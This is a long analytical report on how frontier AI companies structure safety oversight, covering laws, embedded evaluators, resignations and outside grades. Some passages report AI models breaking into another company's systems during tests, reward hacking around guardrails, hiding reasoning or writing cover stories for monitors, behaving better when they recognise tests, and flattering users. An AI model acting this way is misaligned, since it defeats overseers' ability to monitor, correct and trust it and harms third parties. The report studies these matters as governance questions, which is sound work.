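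An auditor could have helped before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face by checking what had happened to earlier warnings, but probably wouldn't have spotted the break-in itself, because auditors work too slowly. Staff observations from late May did not reach the leaders who approved the restart in July. An auditor can test for this kind of fault by, for example, picking twenty reports of odd behavior and tracing how far up the company each one went.

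### What the law requires inside a company

The European Union, California and New York now have rules that affect how frontier developers organize their safety work. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models.

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
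|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Internal structure | Separate duties for overseeing, owning, monitoring and auditing risk | Whatever the company describes in its safety framework | Much the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
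| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European code comes close to requiring the three lines of defense. It calls for a company to define who oversees, owns, monitors and gives assurance about severe risks, and it describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be adequate. In that arrangement, a board committee oversees the process, and the executives who run research and products own the risks. At least one executive who does not run research or products supports and monitors them. Someone such as a head of internal audit then tells the board whether the process works. Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

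Under this model, the executive who monitors risk should not also run research. OpenAI signed the code, but its combined post of vice president of research and safety doesn't fit that description. OpenAI may have given the monitoring duty to someone else, or it may satisfy the regulator in another way, since the model is recommended but not required. A similar question would arise at Anthropic if its Responsible Scaling Officer still runs research. Regulators could ask each company which executive monitors risk and what other duties that person has.

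The code is formally voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements. The European Commission has said it will focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and that they can expect "increased trust" (Institute for Law & AI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). This gives companies a reason to sign, but also a reason to keep their promises vague. The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, and it does not appear to have fined any by early December.

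California lets each company decide how to structure its oversight. A large developer must describe in its framework the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow it, and must use its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer could put its safety team under the head of sales and still comply, as long as its framework described the arrangement accurately. The law is more specific about the anonymous reporting channel it requires. The company must give monthly updates to the person who made a report and brief its officers and directors at least every quarter, so a warning can reach the board even if the manager who received it ignores it.

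In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required protections against misalignment for any model with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that these protections applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The state's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case. Any law that makes companies follow their own rules has the weakness seen here, where the dispute depended on the meaning of a document that OpenAI had written.

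Ziosi et al. (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in carrying out its AI law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York is the nearest example. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. New York is also creating an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will assess developers and publish annual reports, so it could become the closest thing in the United States to a dedicated supervisor of frontier AI. Enforcement has not begun because the RAISE Act does not take effect until January.

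### Evaluators who work inside the company

Bank supervisors also inspired the most prominent proposal of 2026. Amodei (2026) cited the regulators who sometimes work alongside bank staff. His *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, asked every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. On September 29, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

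In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. The company also listed SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early discussions with several organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators with expertise who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

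Anthropic can require METR to remove confidential information from its reports. In return, METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether a finding depends heavily on what is missing. For its November assessment, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a useful compromise because a company that removes inconvenient findings leaves a visible gap, although readers still can't judge the missing evidence.

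SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that this arrangement does little to restrain the company because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges believes that METR as an organization would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants, which treat close personal relationships with a client as conflicts of interest.

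METR's record on closeness is better than this criticism suggests. In its November review, it publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the threshold for automated research. It also has its own funding, with about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. Gyges has a stronger case on authority. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, deterred only by the embarrassment this would cause, whereas a bank cannot send its government supervisors away.

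Evaluators also give thieves another way in to AI companies. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March, and in May tried but failed to reach its internal data through an endpoint that staff had exposed by mistake. METR found no sign that they obtained sensitive information and called both incidents near-misses. An evaluator with an employee's access needs the same security as an employee, which costs money and reduces the number of organizations able to do the job.

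Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 to work from outside the industry, founded an institute to promote audits of frontier AI. In January 2026, he and his co-authors proposed four levels of assurance for these audits. At the lowest level, outsiders examine particular models for a limited time with limited access. At the highest, they check continuously and thoroughly enough to catch a company that is trying to deceive them. Such a scale would make it harder for a company to call a two-week test an audit.

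Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, doubts that there is much to audit yet. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. Models may do well on alignment benchmarks simply because they were trained to. She wants evaluators to work like scientists, proposing explanations and publishing as much evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could tell good evaluators from those that favor the companies. Her proposal conflicts with the redaction rights companies received in exchange for giving METR access, so someone would have to decide how much commercial secrecy the public should accept.

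### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In November Amodei proposed turning parts of this voluntary system into federal law. His outline has five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in detail:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
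2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, internal use or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access".
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a much stronger model might have to wait before it could help build the next one.
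5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would change the position of safety teams the most. A tester overruled by managers would know that a government agency would examine the same model and could stop it. The third principle would legally require companies to give outside evaluators access, instead of leaving the choice to each company. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process when it blocks a model, so that officials can't use this power arbitrarily. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

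Amodei had already argued in June that the government should block dangerous AI and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's framework from that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also asked for regular risk reports from each developer, with a published review of them by at least one qualified outside evaluator. A published review can reveal a problem, but it doesn't by itself give anyone the right to stop the model.

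*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines a proposed framework that would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing office, evaluate models before release. The office could not block a launch, and a developer could go ahead if the office missed its deadline. If the office were slow or understaffed, a model would therefore be released unchecked, whereas a drug batch stays in storage until the plant's quality unit finishes its review. The institute also noted that with only about five frontier companies, government assessors might be quicker and more independent than a new private auditing industry.

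David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own benefit, in this case by supporting rules that large companies can afford and smaller ones can't. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, as quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He thought such rules would not work for the many small, customized models that businesses are adopting.

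Sacks had made a more specific version of this argument in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), and he said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, because computing power gets cheaper every year and more companies will pass any fixed limit. But lawmakers could change the limit. California's is ten times higher, and a revenue condition like the one in its law would exempt most startups.

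Exempting small companies also has a drawback, because a revenue test would not cover many of the smaller models that anyone can download and alter. VandeHei and Allen point out that these models worry safety advocates.

Sacks prefers product liability, meaning lawsuits after a product has harmed someone, to government approval. Europe's strict new liability rules take effect on December 9 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability spares regulators from judging a model in advance, but it works poorly for a disaster too large for the company to pay for. Amodei wants both liability and government approval. Sacks has told CBS News that fears of AI are "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), so he and Amodei also disagree about how large the danger is.

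Critics of Amodei who want more regulation also distrust the source of the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. A speed limit would probably help whichever company was ahead, which is a good reason for someone else to write the details but doesn't show that limits are a bad idea.

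None of this is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to act on AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the administration to veto any regulation.

### How well the comparisons hold up

According to Axios, Amodei has compared AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, which all must meet government safety requirements. The comparison works better as an argument for having a regulator than as a guide to what the regulator would do.

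A quality unit can confidently reject a batch because it can check the batch against numerical limits. A specification might require each tablet to contain between 90% and 110% of the dose on the label, and the manufacturer and the FDA settle such limits before production. AI companies have few thresholds this exact. Anthropic has one, set at twice the normal rate of progress, but METR's calculation of 1.97 from the company's own figures did not settle whether the threshold had been reached, because both sides had to estimate the inputs. OpenAI judged Astra while still working out what a Critical model required. Even if a safety officer had a legal right to reject unsafe models, the officer and the chief executive could disagree about what "unsafe" meant, with no agreed specification to consult.

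Drug testing also depends on the product staying the same while people test it. Anthropic concedes that its models may recognize tests, and a model that does could behave better during them. A rejected batch of drugs is harmless in a warehouse, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during their tests. The power to stop an AI launch therefore falls well short of the quality unit's power unless it also covers tests and internal use.

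Outside inspection is the other big difference. Investigators exposed the faults at Able Laboratories and Boeing because they had a legal right to see the companies' records. Most inspections of AI companies still happen by invitation. An AI company could copy the bank's two reporting lines, but nobody would check whether the board's risk committee ever met the officer. Supervision doesn't guarantee good results, though, since Silicon Valley Bank was heavily supervised and still failed.

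NASA's situation was more like an AI company's. It launched few shuttles, each flight was partly an experiment, and experts had to judge risks that they could not measure well. The Columbia investigators recommended changing who controlled safety funding and waivers of safety requirements, a change that people could accept without agreeing on the size of a risk. An AI company could do the same by giving its safety teams a budget that the head of research doesn't control and by requiring their consent before anyone relaxes a safeguard. These measures would slow the company down. Because AI companies have competitors, as the shuttle program did not, they may not adopt the measures unless the law makes their rivals do the same.

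NASA's practice of sending disagreements up a separate reporting chain would cost much less. OpenAI already records the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and its leaders' decisions. Before a launch, it could send the Safety and Security Committee every recommendation that leaders rejected, without waiting for a director to ask.

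## Whether safety teams restrain their companies or improve their reputation

People who have worked on AI safety teams disagree about whether the teams restrain their companies. Some say safety staff have stopped or changed releases and created tests and frameworks that the whole industry now uses, and that they could not have done this from outside. Others think the teams mainly help companies recruit researchers and reassure regulators and customers, and that they give way once caution costs a lot of money.

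### The argument for working inside

Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's approach in October 2026, in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic tries to raise the bar for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He thinks this works far better when the company is at the frontier.

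Amodei listed things Anthropic had done for safety in the previous year at a cost to its business. It backed California's Senate Bill 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed Claude Mythos and refused to sell to companies based in China. Calvin had listed counterexamples, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause, and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the computing deals were ordinary business and that the policy change gave Anthropic flexibility it needed. He conceded that the company could have handled the comment better.

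His argument is hard to test. If Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to influence its rivals, then almost anything that helps it compete also counts as helping safety. Mowshowitz accepts that the items on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. The list also consists of company decisions, so it doesn't show whether safety staff could have insisted on any of them, though they may have argued for them all.

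Safety frameworks are better evidence that insiders can change an industry, since rivals copied Anthropic's framework and California later made such frameworks binding. Former insiders also contributed, because Anthropic took the idea from METR, which began at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

### The argument that safety sells the company

Critics point to what companies gain from having safety teams. Some researchers will work only for a company that seems to take the dangers seriously, and Jan Leike called OpenAI's unmet pledge of computing power a good way to keep staff. Lawmakers may also see less need for strict rules if a company appears to have strict rules of its own.

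Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how the companies did business or what they wanted from legislators. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said companies had once promised to release new systems only with protections suited to the systems' abilities, but were now planning to release them even when this was demonstrably unsafe. His July judgment looks too sweeping, because that autumn OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic halted general releases of new frontier models.

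Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on November 19, 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A day earlier, a statement led by the Center for AI Safety had drawn attention to the risks the company was taking. By November 24 it had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the center, so they are a party to the dispute. But the tension they point to is real, because a company that tells investors it is unusually careful now has shareholders who lose money when it holds back a model.

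### People who left and people who stayed

William Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI and worked on its Superalignment team, concluded that the company was putting profit ahead of safety. He said he resigned because he "didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI", Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. His conclusion is close to the critics' view that a safety team can exist without changing the company's course.

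Other people who left made different complaints. Steven Adler called the global race toward AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, said companies cared more about the race than about safety, PBS reported. A stronger safety team at one company would not address either complaint, because the company's rivals would keep racing. Miles Brundage mainly wanted more independence, and according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, OpenAI offered to support his work outside the company.

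Many equally worried people have stayed. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the 2026 petition on pacing without resigning. Leike left OpenAI but went straight to Anthropic, so he still thought a frontier developer was a good place to do safety research. Christiano spent five years outside OpenAI before joining its foundation's board.

Safety staff who stay can read test results and object before a launch, while those who leave can speak to the public but soon know less about the models. Each departure may make the remaining team less inclined to object, if the most worried people leave first. Neither group's account is neutral, because staff who stay have salaries and shares to protect and those who leave have reason to believe that leaving was right.

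### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson's case is relevant to this dispute because he ran the work that outsiders mostly rely on to judge OpenAI's safety. In three and a half years at the company, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to 爱范儿's Chinese-language article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026.

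Robinson argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error. The company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response, which it calls iterative deployment. This approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", he wrote in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and he argued that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He gave the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. He also asked readers to imagine autonomous agents that behave like ransomware gangs, lock up hospitals and never sleep, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

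He contrasted this with nuclear power plants and busy airports, which rely on "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). With redundancy, several barriers would have to fail before anyone got hurt. A reactor has more than one way to cool its core, so a stuck valve or a tired operator should not cause a disaster. An AI company working this way would assume that staff will sometimes miss an alert, as they did at OpenAI in June, and build a second barrier that does not depend on anyone noticing the alert.

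Robinson called his colleagues smart and hardworking, but wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He thought new rules and laws would not be enough because the problem was the culture. He wanted AI companies to learn from industries that already know how to operate dangerous systems, and called for a new science of controlling autonomous agents.

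OpenAI told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. Some of these measures add the kind of barriers Robinson wanted. OpenAI did not address the pace of launches in its reply, although it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same week.

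OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* makes a fuller case for iterative deployment. When staff began limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. It could not have written those tests in advance if nobody had thought of the failures.

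This is a serious reply to Robinson, and nuclear plants support it to some extent, since their operators learned a great deal from accidents like Three Mile Island in 1979. But learning from failures works only if they are small and the company notices them quickly. The long-running model's failures were small and quickly noticed, but when other models broke into Hugging Face, the damage reached another company and OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its staff had first seen. Robinson is most persuasive on this point. Engineers understand how reactors fail far better than anyone understands how AI agents do, so AI companies can't simply copy a power plant's plans. They could still run longer trials behind stronger barriers.

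Some online commenters were unmoved. One proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. That would be useful to know, and just as useful to know about the executives who answered Robinson, but it would not settle whether he was right about redundancy.

### Doubts among the staff who remain

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies informed the article. They said that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

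The sources gave two main reasons. The first is that models get better at reward hacking as they improve, which can include getting around guardrails when cheating raises their score. The second is that they show less of their reasoning, and the most advanced ones have hidden it entirely or written a "cover story" for the people checking them. If both reports are accurate, the staff are losing a way to detect cheating just as they need it more.

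Some staff think the problem is fixable, some want to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others think the companies should stop training new models. Several told Axios that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that their leaders would choose profits over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because responsibility starts in training and covers how the company uses its own models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to delays in pretraining a recent model.

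Both sides of the dispute can cite this account. The models that worried staff were still unreleased, as you would expect if internal checks were working, but the people closest to the models did not trust their leaders to keep them unreleased. It is also unclear how many people "many employees" means, and those who speak to reporters may be more alarmed than their colleagues. Anonymous sources are not the only ones concerned, though. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

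### How outsiders grade governance

The most prominent outside rating is the Future of Life Institute's index, whose latest edition came out in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is governance and accountability. These are some of the grades for four American developers:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
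| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ |

The institute collected evidence on each company from policies, research papers, news reports and a survey. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Seven volunteer experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area, judging it against an absolute standard rather than against its rivals. Each expert decided how much weight to give the four indicators behind the governance grade. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged them and kept the individual grades confidential.

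An average can hide a lot of disagreement. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI's C in governance means that all seven reviewers gave it a C or that three gave it an A, one a C and three an F, since both sets of grades average 2.0.

The grades mainly measure what companies have written down or told the institute. This favors companies that describe their procedures well and leaves out what happens when a tester and an executive disagree. Reviewers could not know how often OpenAI's leaders had rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The grades also use evidence only up to June 3, before the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's July reorganization. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

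The institute also campaigns on AI, and its president has publicly criticized Anthropic. At least one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs an advocacy group. This may make the panel stricter than another panel would be, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic came first.

The reviewers' advice is more useful here than the grades because it deals with specific powers. They told OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and told Anthropic to restore its promise to pause. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. They thought Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

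### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A safety team that restrains its company should occasionally stop something expensive that the chief executive wants. No such case is publicly known at a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted costly pauses in 2026, but Altman and Amodei announced or endorsed them. Defenders of safety teams can reply that good staff persuade executives early, without a confrontation. That may be true at Google, where few disputes become public. It is less convincing at OpenAI, whose staff have told reporters about rushed tests, missing chips and the fight over adult mode, and would probably also have mentioned a launch that Altman wanted and safety staff blocked.

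Another test is whether a safety team keeps its chips and jobs after a reorganization or the loss of a powerful patron, as it should if the company values the work for its own sake. The Superalignment team did not keep them. The evidence on Preparedness is mixed, because its work continued after July 2026 but it no longer had a separate head. Outsiders usually can't compare a team's budget before and after a change, because no frontier developer publishes what it spends on each safety team.

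Companies could also publish internal dissent along with a release. A company that wanted its safety staff mainly to reassure people would avoid this, because an objection in a system card would alarm customers. There are partial examples. Anthropic sends internal criticism of its Risk Reports to its board and trust, and METR has publicly disputed one of the company's conclusions. OpenAI admitted that testers had been uneasy about an update that made its model flatter users, but only after withdrawing the update. None of these companies is known to have released a frontier model with a signed objection from its safety staff.

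Staff are unlikely to dissent in public unless they know what they may reveal. Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in July, said after the October dismissals that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But 爱范儿 reports that he thought the kind of information involved was crucial to judging whether the company's action was justified, and that OpenAI had not said what it was.

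### Teams that do both

A safety team can restrain its company and improve its reputation at the same time, and the team's influence may come from that reputation. Once a company has told customers and recruits that its safety staff are excellent, overruling them in public damages its own reputation. Robinson's reports helped OpenAI present its launches as responsible, but they also gave critics test results to use against the company. A reputational benefit is therefore poor evidence that a team does not restrain its company.

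Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture but considers it inadequate, writing that a company can "both be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic's approach would be enough if the main need were competent, conscientious work, but far from enough if the technical problems are harder than that. Much of the disagreement over safety teams is about how hard those problems are. A team that wins only some of its arguments can satisfy people who expect most failures to be small and fixable, but not people who fear that losing one argument could lead to an irreversible failure.

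Influence based on reputation also depends on outsiders seeing what the company does. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept their strongest models for their own use, as some people in the debate Axios described would like, customers would have no release to judge and would not notice if executives ignored a warning. Safety staff would then have to rely on their formal powers over training and internal use, which at most companies are weaker than their influence over launches.
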